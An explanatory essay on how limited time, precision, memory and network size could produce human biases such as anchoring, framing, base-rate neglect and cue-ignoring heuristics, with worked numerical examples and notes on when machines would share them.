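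People may also treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a building is taller than 200 metres probably considers 200 a plausible height. A listener who knows little about the building should move their estimate towards 200, even with unlimited time to think. If this explains anchoring, the effect should depend on the source of the number and vanish when people know that the number is random. Subjects in the wheel of fortune experiment watched the wheel spin and were still anchored, which is evidence against this explanation. Lieder replies that they may still have assumed that nobody would ask the question if the answer were obvious.

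These causes can operate together, because a person has to recall facts before judging which values are plausible and then has to search for a good value. Lieder accepts that selective accessibility probably contributes. None of the three causes explains why an earlier judgment sometimes pushes a later estimate away from it instead of pulling it closer. *The samplr package*, which describes software for simulating minds that reason by sampling, reports that sampling algorithms can produce either effect. A limit on the number of samples therefore doesn't guarantee a pull towards the anchor.

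The stopping-early derivation applies to a machine only if the machine improves its answer in steps, starts from the number it was given, and stops while that number still has some influence. The bias grows with the anchor's distance only if the machine also takes no more steps when it starts further away. Lieder points out that many step-by-step methods have the diminishing returns that make early stopping worthwhile, including gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. But a program that looks up the answer in a table takes no such steps, and one that starts from its own best guess has no reason to end up near an irrelevant number. Each reasoning token in a language model might count as a step. If so, anchoring should weaken as the model writes more before answering.

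### Imagining extreme outcomes first

An agent that chooses between actions by imagining their outcomes has to stop at some point, possibly before it has imagined the outcome that matters most. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, illustrate this with Russian roulette. They give survival a utility of 1, for the thrill, and death a utility of minus one billion. Suppose an agent imagines each outcome with its true probability and averages the utilities. If it imagines only one outcome, that outcome will be survival five times in six, and the agent will agree to play. It would have to imagine 51 outcomes to refuse 99.99 percent of the time. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, it would have to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of including the disaster.

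The authors' solution is importance sampling, in which the agent imagines some outcomes more often than they occur and then gives them less weight to compensate. They looked for the sampling rates that make the estimated utility as accurate as possible. As the number of samples grows, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, so they chose the rates that minimise variance:

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

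Here q(o) is how often the agent imagines outcome o, p(o) is the outcome's probability, u(o) is its utility, and "∝" means "is proportional to". The ideal formula would compare u(o) with the action's expected utility, but the agent is still trying to find that out, so it uses ū, the average utility from similar past decisions. This method is called utility-weighted sampling. An agent that uses it to consider Russian roulette almost always thinks of death first, and that one imagined outcome is enough for it to decide.

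In a smaller example from the same paper, overweighting extreme outcomes improves the agent's choice but makes it imagine winning far more often than it would win. The agent chooses between a certain $1 and a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $99 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1. The ticket is the better choice because it is worth $9 on average. Compared with the certain dollar, winning is $98 better and losing is $2 worse, so the agent imagines wins and losses in the proportion 0.1 × 98 to 0.9 × 2, or 9.8 to 1.8. This means it imagines winning 84 percent of the time. If it imagines two outcomes, counts how many favour each option and flips a coin when they tie, it will also choose the ticket 84 percent of the time. An agent that imagined two outcomes at their true rates and averaged the payoffs would choose it only 19 percent of the time.

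Suppose someone asks the first agent how often such tickets win. It weights each imagined outcome by 1/|u(o) − ū|, which corrects for the distorted sampling if there are many samples. Its average answer is 84 percent with one sample and 72 percent with two, and it falls to the true 10 percent only with a great many. The sampling that leads to good choices also produces an availability bias, the tendency to overestimate how often things happen when they come to mind easily.

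Overweighting extreme events can make people seem reckless about gambles with a rare jackpot, which look better than they are, and timid about gambles with a rare catastrophe, which look worse than they are.

To test the prediction about frequencies, Lieder and colleagues asked people how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. Among the 78 people who passed the attention checks, events with higher average extremity ratings tended to be overestimated more on average (rank correlation 0.46). People overestimated suicides about tenfold and murders about 160-fold, but they underestimated by half the number of people who had moved home.

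Many of the most extreme events on the list were also rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events. Heavy news coverage of murders could also cause overestimates, by distorting what people learn rather than what they recall. Experiments by Ludvig, Madan and Spetch provide cleaner evidence, because they compared extreme and moderate outcomes that had occurred equally often. People remembered the extreme outcomes more often and gave them more weight in decisions. The derivation still has a gap, because it considers variance and ignores bias, an approximation that is most accurate with many samples, while the theory is about agents that take few.

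A machine would also overweight extreme events if it judged actions from a few simulated or remembered outcomes, the stakes of those outcomes varied greatly, and it had some way of considering the high-stakes ones first. In people, strong emotion strengthens memories, which may bring high-stakes outcomes to mind first. A machine would need a substitute, either learned in training or built in by a designer. When it has a short list of outcomes with known probabilities, it can calculate the expected utility exactly instead of sampling.

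### Judging probabilities from a few samples

Someone who imagines four days like today and pictures rain on none of them should not conclude that rain is impossible. With so few samples, simple counting often gives answers of 0 or 100 percent. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people correct for this with a generic prior, a starting assumption that they apply to every question. If M of the N samples include the event, the estimate is

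(M + b) / (N + 2b)

where b is the strength of the prior. The formula works as if the agent had seen b extra samples with the event and b without it. Since M is Np on average, where p is the true probability, the average estimate is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b)

With ten samples and b = 1, an event with a probability of 90 percent gets an average estimate of 83 percent, and one with a probability of 10 percent gets 17 percent. The estimates are too close to 50 percent, which is a form of conservatism. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall, Sundh and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in people, who overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. This is shrinkage again, and it reduces the mean squared error of ten-sample estimates by a sixth if all probabilities from 0 to 100 percent are equally common.

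The correction can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose the true probability that Linda is a bank teller is 2 percent, and that she is a feminist bank teller 1.6 percent. Suppose also that people take ten samples for the first statement but only four for the second, perhaps because a more detailed scenario takes longer to imagine. With b = 1, the average estimates are

bank teller: (10 × 0.02 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 10.0 percent

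feminist bank teller: (4 × 0.016 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 17.7 percent

The estimate based on fewer samples moves further towards 50 percent and ends up higher. If the agent draws separate samples for the two statements, it will give the conjunction the higher estimate 83 percent of the time, about as often as Tversky and Kahneman's subjects did. With ten samples for each statement, the average estimates are in the right order, and the agent makes the mistake only 12 percent of the time, by chance. The explanation therefore depends heavily on unequal sample sizes. It also applies only to unlikely events. If the probabilities were 90 and 88 percent, taking fewer samples for the conjunction would lower its estimate.

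The "probability theory plus noise" model makes many of the same predictions by assuming that people count their samples without a prior and occasionally misread one. If they misread one sample in twelve, a 2 percent event gets an average estimate of 0.02 × 11/12 + 0.98 × 1/12, which is again 10 percent. Zhu and colleagues show that the two models' average predictions match for single events and conjunctions but differ for conditional probabilities, such as the chance of rain given that it is cloudy. In two experiments, their own model fitted the average judgments better. Either model could better match the spread of individual answers, depending on how many samples the researchers assumed.

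A machine would share these errors only if it judged probabilities by counting a small number of samples and its prior were centred on 50 percent. A trained agent may learn a different centre. If the events it met in training had an average probability of 10 percent, it would do better to shrink its estimates towards 10 percent. It would then underestimate an event with a probability of 30 percent, which the Bayesian sampler overestimates. The conjunction fallacy also requires separate samples for the two statements. An agent that used the same ten imagined Lindas for both could never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers.

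## Why would limited precision cause framing effects?

An agent with plenty of data and time may still have limited precision. If it has only a limited number of distinguishable internal states, it can't represent every amount exactly, so it must choose using approximations. Making the best use of those approximations can lead it to refuse good gambles, to choose differently depending on which amounts it has met recently, and to change its answer when someone rewords the question.

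### Noisy amounts and small gambles

Many people turn down small bets that are slightly in their favour. The textbook explanation is that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, so winning adds less utility than losing takes away. But a few dollars barely change anyone's wealth, so this effect should be tiny for small bets. The economist Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000 that if someone's utility curved sharply enough to justify refusing such bets, they would also refuse extremely favourable large ones, which seems absurd.

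Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, attribute the caution to noise instead. Their agent only wants to make as much money as possible on average. It chooses between a certain amount C and a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. Its decision relies on noisy readings of the two amounts:

reading of X = log X + random error with standard deviation ν

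The reading of C has the same form, with its own independent error. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so $5 and $10 are as far apart as $50 and $100. People judge numbers of dots in roughly this way. The difference they need to tell two displays apart grows in proportion to the number of dots. Their estimates of prices follow a similar pattern, even though they learned the prices as written numbers.

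The agent then does what the buyer with the noisy scale did, and shrinks each reading towards the middle of the range it expects. If the logarithms of the amounts it expects have a standard deviation of σ, the best weight on a reading is

β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Shrinking both amounts towards the same middle value brings them closer together. The agent typically perceives a true ratio of X/C as (X/C)ᵝ.

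In an experiment published in 1951, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly asked people whether they would pay 5 cents for a 50 percent chance of winning X cents. Khaw and colleagues fit one person's answers with σ = 0.26 and ν = 0.07, which gives β = 0.93. A prize of 10 cents, twice the price, would make the bet fair. But an agent with these values typically perceives that prize as only 2^0.93 = 1.91 times the price, so the bet looks slightly bad. Because its readings vary, the agent still accepts the bet 31 percent of the time. It accepts half the time when the prize is 10.5 cents and 91 percent of the time at 12 cents. The real person accepted half the time at about 10.7 cents.

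Only ratios matter in this model, so the agent is as cautious with small stakes as with large ones. With a price of $5, for example, the halfway point is $10.52. Doubling the noise raises the halfway point from 10.5 to 12.2 cents and makes choices more erratic, so a noisier agent should be both more cautious and less consistent.

Khaw and colleagues tested these predictions on 20 students, who each made several hundred choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble. The certain amount ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the gamble offered a 58 percent chance of winning between one and four times as much. They used awkward numbers to discourage arithmetic. How often the students gambled depended mostly on the ratio of the prize to the certain amount, whatever the stakes, although they responded less sharply to this ratio when the certain amount was $31.40. Students whose choices were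 more random also tended to be more cautious. Garcia and colleagues found the same link when they repeated the study. They also found that people who compared numbers of dots less precisely made more random and more cautious choices about money. Theories that treat caution and randomness as separate traits don't predict this link.

But the direction of the bias depends on what the agent expects. In the model, the agent expects prizes and certain amounts to come from the same distribution. If the agent in the 5-cent example had instead learned that prizes are typically twice as large as certain amounts, shrinkage would leave a ratio of two unchanged, and the agent would judge a fair bet to be fair. If it expected prizes to be four times as large, it would accept a prize of 9.5 cents half the time, even though that bet loses money on average. In the students' experiment, the middle prize was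 twice the certain amount, and a prize of 1.72 times the certain amount made the gamble fair. Students who had fully learned the typical ratio should have gambled slightly too often, so the model explains their caution only if they kept expectations formed elsewhere.

A machine will have this bias only if it loses information about the amounts and then chooses by rough comparison. A machine that stores 5 and 10 exactly and multiplies by the probability won't have it. Neither will one that only compresses the amounts, since an exact logarithm can be converted back to the original amount. Khaw and colleagues make a similar exception for people. Noise doesn't lead people to choose $20 over $22, they say, and people can calculate an expected value exactly if they take enough care.

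### Precision depends on the range of amounts

Suppose an agent has eight internal states for representing amounts. If all the amounts lie between $16 and $24, each state can cover $1. If they lie between $8 and $32, each state has to cover $3, and the agent may no longer be able to tell $21 from $22. Efficient coding is the principle that an agent should devote most of its limited precision to the inputs it expects most often. Glimcher (2022) argues that much of the inconsistency in human choice reflects this kind of trade-off, because each increase in precision uses resources and brings a smaller benefit than the last.

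Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, tested the principle by changing the range of payoffs. They asked 150 students to choose between a certain amount and a 50 percent chance of a prize. In the narrow condition, the certain amounts ran from $8 to $12 and the prizes from $16 to $24. In the wide condition, the ranges were $4 to $16 and $8 to $32. Each condition had 300 choices, including the same 30 pairs of options, so the researchers could compare identical decisions across the two ranges. Raising the certain amount by $1 made students 18.6 percentage points more likely to take it in the narrow condition, but only 13.7 points more likely in the wide one. Students also decided faster in the narrow condition, averaging 1.97 seconds compared with 2.20.

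Practice can't easily explain the difference. Students who began with the narrow range became less sensitive to the amounts when the range widened, even though they had already seen the 30 shared choices once. But they may have been reacting to the last few amounts they saw, without having learned the whole range.

In a second task, which involved no gambling, students judged whether a number was above or below 65. Their accuracy on numbers from 56 to 74 was 95.0 percent when all the numbers shown came from that range and 92.3 percent when the numbers ranged from 31 to 99. Students who were noisier in this task also tended to be noisier with gambles, but the correlation was modest (0.30).

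The published version of *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* reports another experiment, in which the researchers made large payoffs more frequent. People then perceived the gamble's prize more accurately and took more risks. So the same mechanism can make an agent bolder or more cautious, depending on which amounts it has adapted to.

Efficient coding also counteracts the overweighting of extreme events, because an agent that reserves its precision for common values will represent rare extremes poorly. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2021) call this "outlier blindness" and suggest that it leads investors to neglect the risk of rare, very large losses. Which effect is stronger in a given agent depends on whether the agent has more trouble recalling an extreme outcome or representing its size.

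For a trained network, the relevant range may be the range of amounts in its training data. If its internal code stays fixed after training, the network will represent the amounts that were common in training most precisely, even when it is used where other amounts are common. Only a network that keeps adjusting its code would adapt to a recent change in range, as the students did.

### Failing to see that two descriptions match

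An agent with perfectly precise numbers can still be sensitive to wording. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, considers agents that don't know everything that follows from what they know. In Lipman's example, someone can take either $100 or a box. According to a message on a blackboard, the box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the message logically implies that the box contains $200, so standard decision theory treats choosing the box as choosing a certain $200, even though anyone who hasn't worked out the digit will see a gamble.

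If the alternative is raised from $100 to $190, someone who thinks all ten digits are equally likely and cares only about the average payoff will take the $190, because they value the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180. If the blackboard had listed the contents as $200, the same person would have taken the box. The two descriptions are logically equivalent but lead to different choices, which makes this a framing effect.

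Lipman represents such a person as maximising expected utility over a set of worlds, some of them impossible, such as one where the digit is 1. The theorist infers these worlds from the person's choices. If the person responds differently to two equivalent descriptions, the model includes a world where one is true and the other false.

Since Lipman's model starts from choices, it can't predict which equivalences an agent will miss or which description it will prefer. It also excludes an agent with a fixed time budget, because it requires that an agent who can deduce B from A and C from B can also deduce C from A. An agent with time for only one deduction could work out B when told A, and C when told B, but when told only A it would run out of time before reaching C.

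If P ≠ NP, an agent with limited time must sometimes treat equivalent descriptions differently, which is a framing effect, or treat different descriptions alike. For example, two lists of conditions for a party might allow exactly the same guest lists, and under that assumption no fast method can always tell whether they do. A fast agent that never made either mistake would provide such a method. An agent could avoid framing effects entirely by ignoring descriptions, but then it would also ignore real differences.

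If this explanation is right, a machine should show framing effects mainly where it is hard to work out that two descriptions are equivalent, and extra computing time should reduce them. The disease problem fits poorly, because working out the equivalence there only requires subtracting 200 from 600, which subjects could surely do. They may not have thought to do it, or they may have seen the equivalence and reacted to the wording anyway, a possibility Lipman leaves out of the model.

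### What a speaker's wording reveals

An agent should sometimes respond to how something is worded. Shoppers rate ground beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". One explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations. Leong and colleagues (2017) describe another, in which "lean" prompts people to recall favourable facts first, and therefore more of them. Under both explanations, responding to the wording is an error.

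Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, point out that two logically equivalent descriptions may still carry different information, because a listener can learn something from which one the speaker chose. They call descriptions information equivalent only if the speaker's wording gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that describing ground beef as "75% lean" may imply that ground beef is typically less lean, while "25% fat" may imply that it is typically less fatty.

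Suppose a shopper doesn't know how lean beef normally is, and thinks this beef equally likely to be leaner or fattier than usual. Suppose also that butchers give the lean percentage for 80 percent of their leaner beef but only 40 percent of their fattier beef, and otherwise give the fat percentage. By Bayes' rule, a shopper who reads "75% lean" should raise the probability that the beef is leaner than usual to

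0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67 percent

A shopper who reads "25% fat" should lower their probability estimate to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25 percent. Shoppers who read different labels for the same beef are right to rate it differently, and would be even with unlimited precision and computing time.

The effect should disappear, though, if the shopper already knows how lean beef usually is, or knows that a coin toss determined the wording. If it persists, the speaker's choice of words can't be the whole cause. A machine can respond rationally to leaked information only if it has had a chance to learn how speakers choose their words. A network trained only on amounts and payoffs has had no such chance, so leakage could not explain any framing effect it showed.

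### Caution with gains and gambling with losses

Missed equivalences and leaked information can push choices in any direction. The noisy code can produce the specific human pattern of caution over gains and risk-taking over losses, but only under several further assumptions.

Kahneman and Tversky reported a version of this pattern with money in 1979. In a version scaled down to the amounts used above, one group receives 10 cents, then chooses between 5 more for certain and a 50 percent chance of 10 more. Another group receives 20 cents, then chooses between losing 5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of losing 10. Both groups face the same choice between ending up with 15 cents for certain and an even chance of 10 or 20. In the original experiment, most of the first group took the certain option and most of the second group gambled.

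Khaw and colleagues' agent does the same, though its objective depends only on its final total. It has to represent each amount as the question presents it before it can combine them. In the first version, it tends to underestimate the 10-cent prize relative to the certain 5 cents, and it gambles 31 percent of the time. In the second, it tends to underestimate the 10-cent loss in the same way, which makes the gamble look better, and it gambles 69 percent of the time.

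This result depends on two conditions that limited precision alone does not guarantee. First, the agent must encode gains and losses as separate amounts. If it first worked out the final totals and encoded those, both versions would give it the same inputs and the framing effect would disappear. Second, the agent must expect the larger and smaller amounts to come from the same distribution, because different expectations can remove or reverse its caution about gains.

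The model also underestimates the size of the effect in the disease problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 72 percent of subjects chose the certain option when the wording was about lives saved, and 78 percent chose the gamble when the wording was about deaths. If the noise is set to match the first figure, the model predicts that only 59 percent will gamble when the wording is about deaths.

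The agent's reading of probabilities may also be noisy. If it expects probabilities around 50 percent and puts a weight of 0.8 on its reading of the log odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), it will typically treat a 1 percent chance as about 2.5 percent. It may then gamble on an unlikely gain and pay too much to avoid an unlikely loss, the reverse of its behaviour at moderate probabilities. People show this reversal too. *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting* (Frydman and Jin, 2023) applies efficient coding to probabilities, so in its theory the distortion depends on which probabilities the agent expects to meet.

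### Loss aversion

Kahneman and Tversky's own explanation of these choices is prospect theory. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further dollar matters less the further it is from that point. People are also loss-averse, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size, so they might refuse an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10.

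Precision models give a reason for the first two claims. A limited code has to represent amounts relative to some range, and a noisy logarithmic code makes an agent less sensitive to each further dollar as amounts grow. The models don't specify the reference point, which could be what the agent already owns, what it expected to receive, or the middle of the range it has recently seen.

Loss aversion does not follow from noise. If the agent encodes gains and losses equally well and expects them to be of similar size, it will accept an even chance of winning or losing $10 exactly half the time. Khaw and colleagues show that it can become loss-averse if it expects losses and gains to follow different distributions. Suppose the two distributions have the same spread on the logarithmic scale but different middles. The ratio of gain to loss at which the agent is indifferent is then

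G/L = (typical loss / typical gain)^(1/β − 1)

With β = 0.93, as in the 5-cent example, an agent that expected losses to be typically twice as large as gains would require a gain of only $10.52 to risk losing $10. It would require $20 only if it expected losses to be typically about 14,000 times as large as gains. If the noise were as large as the spread of amounts, so that β = 0.5, it would require $20 if it expected losses to be typically twice as large. Khaw and colleagues leave open whether people's expectations have the required form.

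These models also don't include a dislike of losing itself. Their agent treats losing $10 only as having $10 less, but a person may perceive both amounts in a bet correctly and still refuse it because losing would hurt more than winning would please. If the agent gets exact amounts and enough time to calculate, loss aversion caused by imprecision should disappear, but loss aversion caused by a dislike of losing should remain.

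## Why would limited memory and network size cause base-rate neglect and simple heuristics?

In the models of early stopping and limited precision, a theorist chose the agent's procedure and then worked out its errors. For a trained agent, the theorist can specify only its size and the questions it practises on, and let training find the procedure. This approach offers an answer to the old puzzle of why people give too little weight to base rates in some tasks and too little to new evidence in others.

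### A small network that learns to answer probability questions

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, propose that the brain relies partly on amortized inference. Because the brain's capacity is limited, its learned answers are most accurate for the questions it meets most often. They measure both kinds of error with one equation:

log posterior odds = αP × log prior odds + αL × log likelihood ratio

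The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Bayes' rule gives both a weight of 1. An agent shows base-rate neglect when αP, its weight on the prior odds, is below 1, and conservatism when αL, its weight on the likelihood ratio, is below 1. It can show both at once.

Suppose 85 percent of a city's taxis are blue and 15 percent are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time reports that the taxi in a hit-and-run was green. The correct probability that it was green is 41 percent. If the weight on the base rate, αP, is 0.5, the estimate rises to 63 percent. If αP is 0, the estimate is 80 percent, as if the two colours were equally common.

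Dasgupta's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), develops the theory and describes a very small network for answering such questions. Of its five inputs, one gives the base rate, two give the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and two describe the evidence. The inputs feed a layer of hidden units, usually one or two, each of which combines them into a single number. An output unit then turns the result into a probability. The hidden layer is a bottleneck. If it has only one unit, any two questions that produce the same number there must get the same answer.

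Training adjusts the network's connections, φ, to minimise its average error over the training questions:

φ* = argmin E[ D(Q, P) ], where D(Q, P) = Σ Q(h) log( Q(h) / P(h|d) )

Here Q(h) is the probability the network gives to hypothesis h, and P(h|d) is the correct probability given the data d. D is zero when the two match. E averages over the training questions, so accuracy on a common question counts for more than accuracy on a rare one.

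The network can be trained without anyone working out the correct posterior. The question already includes P(d|h) and P(h), and replacing P(h|d) in the formula with their product changes the result only by an amount that doesn't depend on the network's answer.

Dasgupta ran the network on questions from 15 experiments in which people judged which of two urns some balls came from. In a meta-analysis of such experiments, the economist Daniel Benjamin had found that people's αL was usually below 1 and was lower for larger samples and for urns that were easier to tell apart. A network with two hidden units reproduced all three findings and also neglected base rates. It gave almost the same answer to every question whose correct log odds were above 5 (a probability above 99.3 percent). With eight hidden units, the network's answers were almost exactly right and its base-rate neglect mostly disappeared.

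Like people, the small network also responded too strongly to the proportion of heads in a series of coin spins compared with the number of spins. Suppose a coin lands on one side three times in five, but nobody knows which side. Only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, so 3 heads in 3 spins is exactly as good evidence as 10 heads in 17. Either result makes it 77 percent probable that the coin favours heads. Griffin and Tversky found that people gave the proportion a weight of 0.81 and the number of spins a weight of 0.31, when both should have been 1. The network's weights were 0.67 and 0.48. In the questions it practised on, the proportion explained much more of the variation in the correct answers, so a network that couldn't track everything did best by tracking the proportion.

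### The training questions set the direction of the error

The theory predicts that the same agent will neglect base rates after one kind of practice and neglect evidence after another kind. Dasgupta reports a test with 201 online participants. In each question, a wheel of fortune selected one of two urns, and another player drew a ball from it. Participants saw the wheel's odds, the contents of both urns and the colour of the ball, then judged which urn the ball came from.

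For the first 80 questions, one group had informative wheels, which favoured one urn with a probability of 70 to 90 percent. Their urns were hard to tell apart, because the main colour made up only 50 or 60 percent of the balls. The other group had these numbers swapped, which made the urns more informative than the wheels. Both groups then answered the same kinds of test question.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a limited agent can use the wheel or the ball, but not both. Its error, measured in log odds, is then what the ignored source would have contributed. With informative wheels, and each setting equally common, the mean squared error is 0.08 if the agent ignores the ball and 2.49 if it ignores the wheel, so it should learn from this practice to ignore the ball. With informative urns the two errors are swapped, and it should learn to ignore the wheel.

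Dasgupta trained 40 networks on the questions participants had seen. The table shows the weights people and networks gave each source in the test.

| | After informative wheels | After informative urns |
|---|---|---|
| People: base rate (αP) | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| People: ball (αL) | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Networks: base rate (αP) | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Networks: ball (αL) | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Practice moved people's weights in the predicted direction, but much less than it moved the networks'. If a wheel favours the left urn by 80 to 20 and a ball favours the right urn just as strongly, the correct probability for the left urn is 50 percent. With these weights, people would give it 56 percent after practice with informative wheels and 45 percent after practice with informative urns, while the networks would give 69 and 36 percent. People came to the experiment with years of other experience, whereas the networks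 had practised only this task.

Another of Dasgupta's analyses makes it less likely that people were simply learning about their environment in the ideal way. In an experiment by Gershman, 117 people predicted the payoffs of slot machines. The machines' average payoffs varied widely in one group and were similar in the other. People in the first group changed their predictions more after a new payoff, even when the change should have been the same in both groups under a Bayesian model. A network with two hidden units reproduced this difference, but a second Bayesian model, which had to learn how much the machines varied, did not.

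If the base rate never changes during training, the network may ignore it completely. Experimenters often tell one group that 85 percent of the taxis are blue and another that 85 percent are green, so each person sees only one base rate. Changing the share of green taxis from 15 to 85 percent should raise the correct answer from 41 to 96 percent. Networks trained on a single base rate didn't respond to this change at all. They had in effect built the usual base rate into their answers, like the agent that learned to answer "about 82 percent" to every positive coronavirus test. Networks trained on both base rates did respond, but too weakly. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had found that people also respond more to base rates when they see more than one. Dasgupta acknowledges that it is extreme to assume a person has never met any other question.

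Networks also did worse when the correct answers were unlike those in training. Their answers correlated at 0.78 with the correct answers when the correct answers followed the same distribution as in training, and at 0.14 when they followed a different one. People likewise reason more accurately about medical and other everyday problems when the stated probabilities are realistic.

Eight hidden units provided enough capacity for urn problems, so a large network that specialised in them should not have this bias. A large network could still have it if many other tasks competed for the same units, or if its training put little weight on answering these problems correctly.

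### Learning which cues to ignore

Many decisions involve several cues, such as a film's rating, director and awards. Suppose the correct weights for four cues are 5, 2, 1 and 1. Film A is one unit better on the first cue, and film B is one unit better on each of the others. A is the better film, because its advantage of 5 is larger than B's advantage of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Someone who looks only at the most important cue will choose A, and someone who gives every cue the same weight will choose B. But if the first cue's correct weight were 3, B would be better and the person who looks only at that cue would be wrong.

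Binz, Gershman and colleagues, in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, ask when a limited agent would learn each of these shortcuts. They use a recurrent network, which reads examples one at a time and carries a summary forward from each to the next. In each task, the network compares ten pairs of options and finds out after each guess which option was better. The correct weights change from task to task, so training on many tasks teaches the network a general method of learning weights. Training minimises

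prediction error + β × description length

The description length is the amount of information needed to specify the network's connections. With β = 0, the network can be arbitrarily complex. A higher β favours networks with few active connections.

The method that emerged depended on what information about the cues was built into the task. When the cues always came in order of importance, a network with β = 0.01 relied almost entirely on the top one. When higher values were always better but the order was unknown, it gave all the cues nearly equal weight. When neither the order nor the directions were given, it learned separate weights for the cues. Networks with no length penalty also leaned towards the shortcuts when they had seen few examples, a stage at which simple rules help by keeping variance low, but they later combined the cues more fully. The length penalty made the shortcuts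 persist as the number of examples grew.

Binz and colleagues tested these predictions in three studies with German students, who guessed which of two aliens would win a sports competition. Each student played 30 rounds of ten guesses. In the first study, 28 students saw four cues in order of importance, and the one-cue rule best fitted the choices of 23. In the second, the researchers told 24 students that higher values were always better, and equal weighting best fitted the choices of all 24. In the third, 27 students received neither piece of information, and the length-limited network best fitted the choices of 22. In all three studies, students whose choices fitted a simpler network also tended to answer faster.

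Earlier experiments had mostly found one-cue decisions when looking up cues took money, time or memory, but here all the cues were free and in plain view. Still, the instructions may have suggested the shortcuts. A student who hears that the top cue is the best predictor might rely on it even with no limit on description length. The ideal learner used for comparison also ignored the information about order and direction, which made it a weaker benchmark. The third study used only two cues, because many students had scored at or near chance in a version with four.

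Relying on one cue gives the best cue too much weight, while weighting all cues equally gives it too little. Which bias a limit on description length produces therefore depends on the environment.

### Habit as a simple policy

Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman apply a similar idea to actions under the name policy compression. A policy gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. Its complexity is the mutual information between situations and actions, which measures how much the agent's actions depend on its situation. An agent that always does the same thing has a policy of zero complexity. If the agent maximises its average reward while keeping complexity below a fixed limit, its best policy is

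π(a|s) ∝ P(a) × exp(β × Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and P(a) is how often the agent takes that action across all situations. A higher limit on complexity allows a higher β, which makes the reward count for more and habit for less.

Suppose a driver should turn left at a junction on 80 percent of days and right on 20 percent, and the correct turn is worth one unit more than the wrong one. With β = 2, the best policy turns the wrong way on 1.6 percent of left-turn days and 53 percent of right-turn days. It uses about 0.2 bits of information per decision, compared with 0.72 for a driver who always turns correctly. If β falls below 1.39, the best policy is to turn left every day.

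The errors favour the usual action because P(a) appears in the formula. If each turn were correct on half the days, the driver would make mistakes 12 percent of the time whichever turn was correct. But an agent has to estimate P(a) from its own behaviour, so a run of left turns can make another left turn more likely even when both turns are correct equally often. In 2020 Gershman used this effect to explain perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice more often than its rewards justify.

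### Deciding with only a few memory states

An agent may also have too little memory to record the evidence. In a model that the economist Andrea Wilson published in 2014, an agent receives a long series of clues and must eventually decide which of two things is true. It has too few memory states to count the clues, and each clue can only move it from one state to another. According to *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018), Wilson's two main results are that the best such agent ignores every clue except the strongest one on each side, and that it rarely leaves the most confident state on either side once it gets there.

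For example, a juror might have five memory states, from 1 (surely innocent) to 5 (surely guilty), and move one state at a time. If the defendant is guilty, 30 percent of clues are strong evidence of guilt, 26 percent are weak evidence of guilt, 24 percent are weak evidence of innocence, and 20 percent are strong evidence of innocence. If the defendant is innocent, the percentages are reversed. The juror eventually gives the verdict at the nearer end of the scale, or flips a coin if in state 3.

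A juror who responds only to strong clues and readily leaves the end states is right 73 percent of the time in the long run. This rises to 84 percent if the juror almost never leaves the end states. The two ends are four steps apart, and each step towards the truth is 30/20 = 1.5 times as likely as a step away from it, so the juror is about five times (1.5⁴) as likely to be at the correct end as at the wrong one. A juror who readily leaves the ends spends more time in the middle states, which are a less reliable guide to the truth. If the juror who almost never leaves the ends also responded to weak clues, the ratio for each step would fall to 56/44 and accuracy would fall to 72 percent.

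The same design makes first impressions persist. A juror who starts in the middle reaches the wrong end first 31 percent of the time, and may stay there through much contrary evidence. Two jurors can also hear the same clues and end up on opposite sides. Suppose one starts in state 2 and the other in state 3, and the first strong clue suggests innocence. The juror in state 2 moves to state 1 and is stuck there. The juror in state 3 moves only to state 2, and later evidence of guilt can move that juror to state 5.

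Wilson's results assume that the agent receives many clues before deciding and that the truth never changes. Halpern and colleagues point out that if the truth can change, an agent that gets stuck in its end states is no longer optimal. An agent with enough memory to keep an exact count also has no reason to ignore weak clues or favour early ones.

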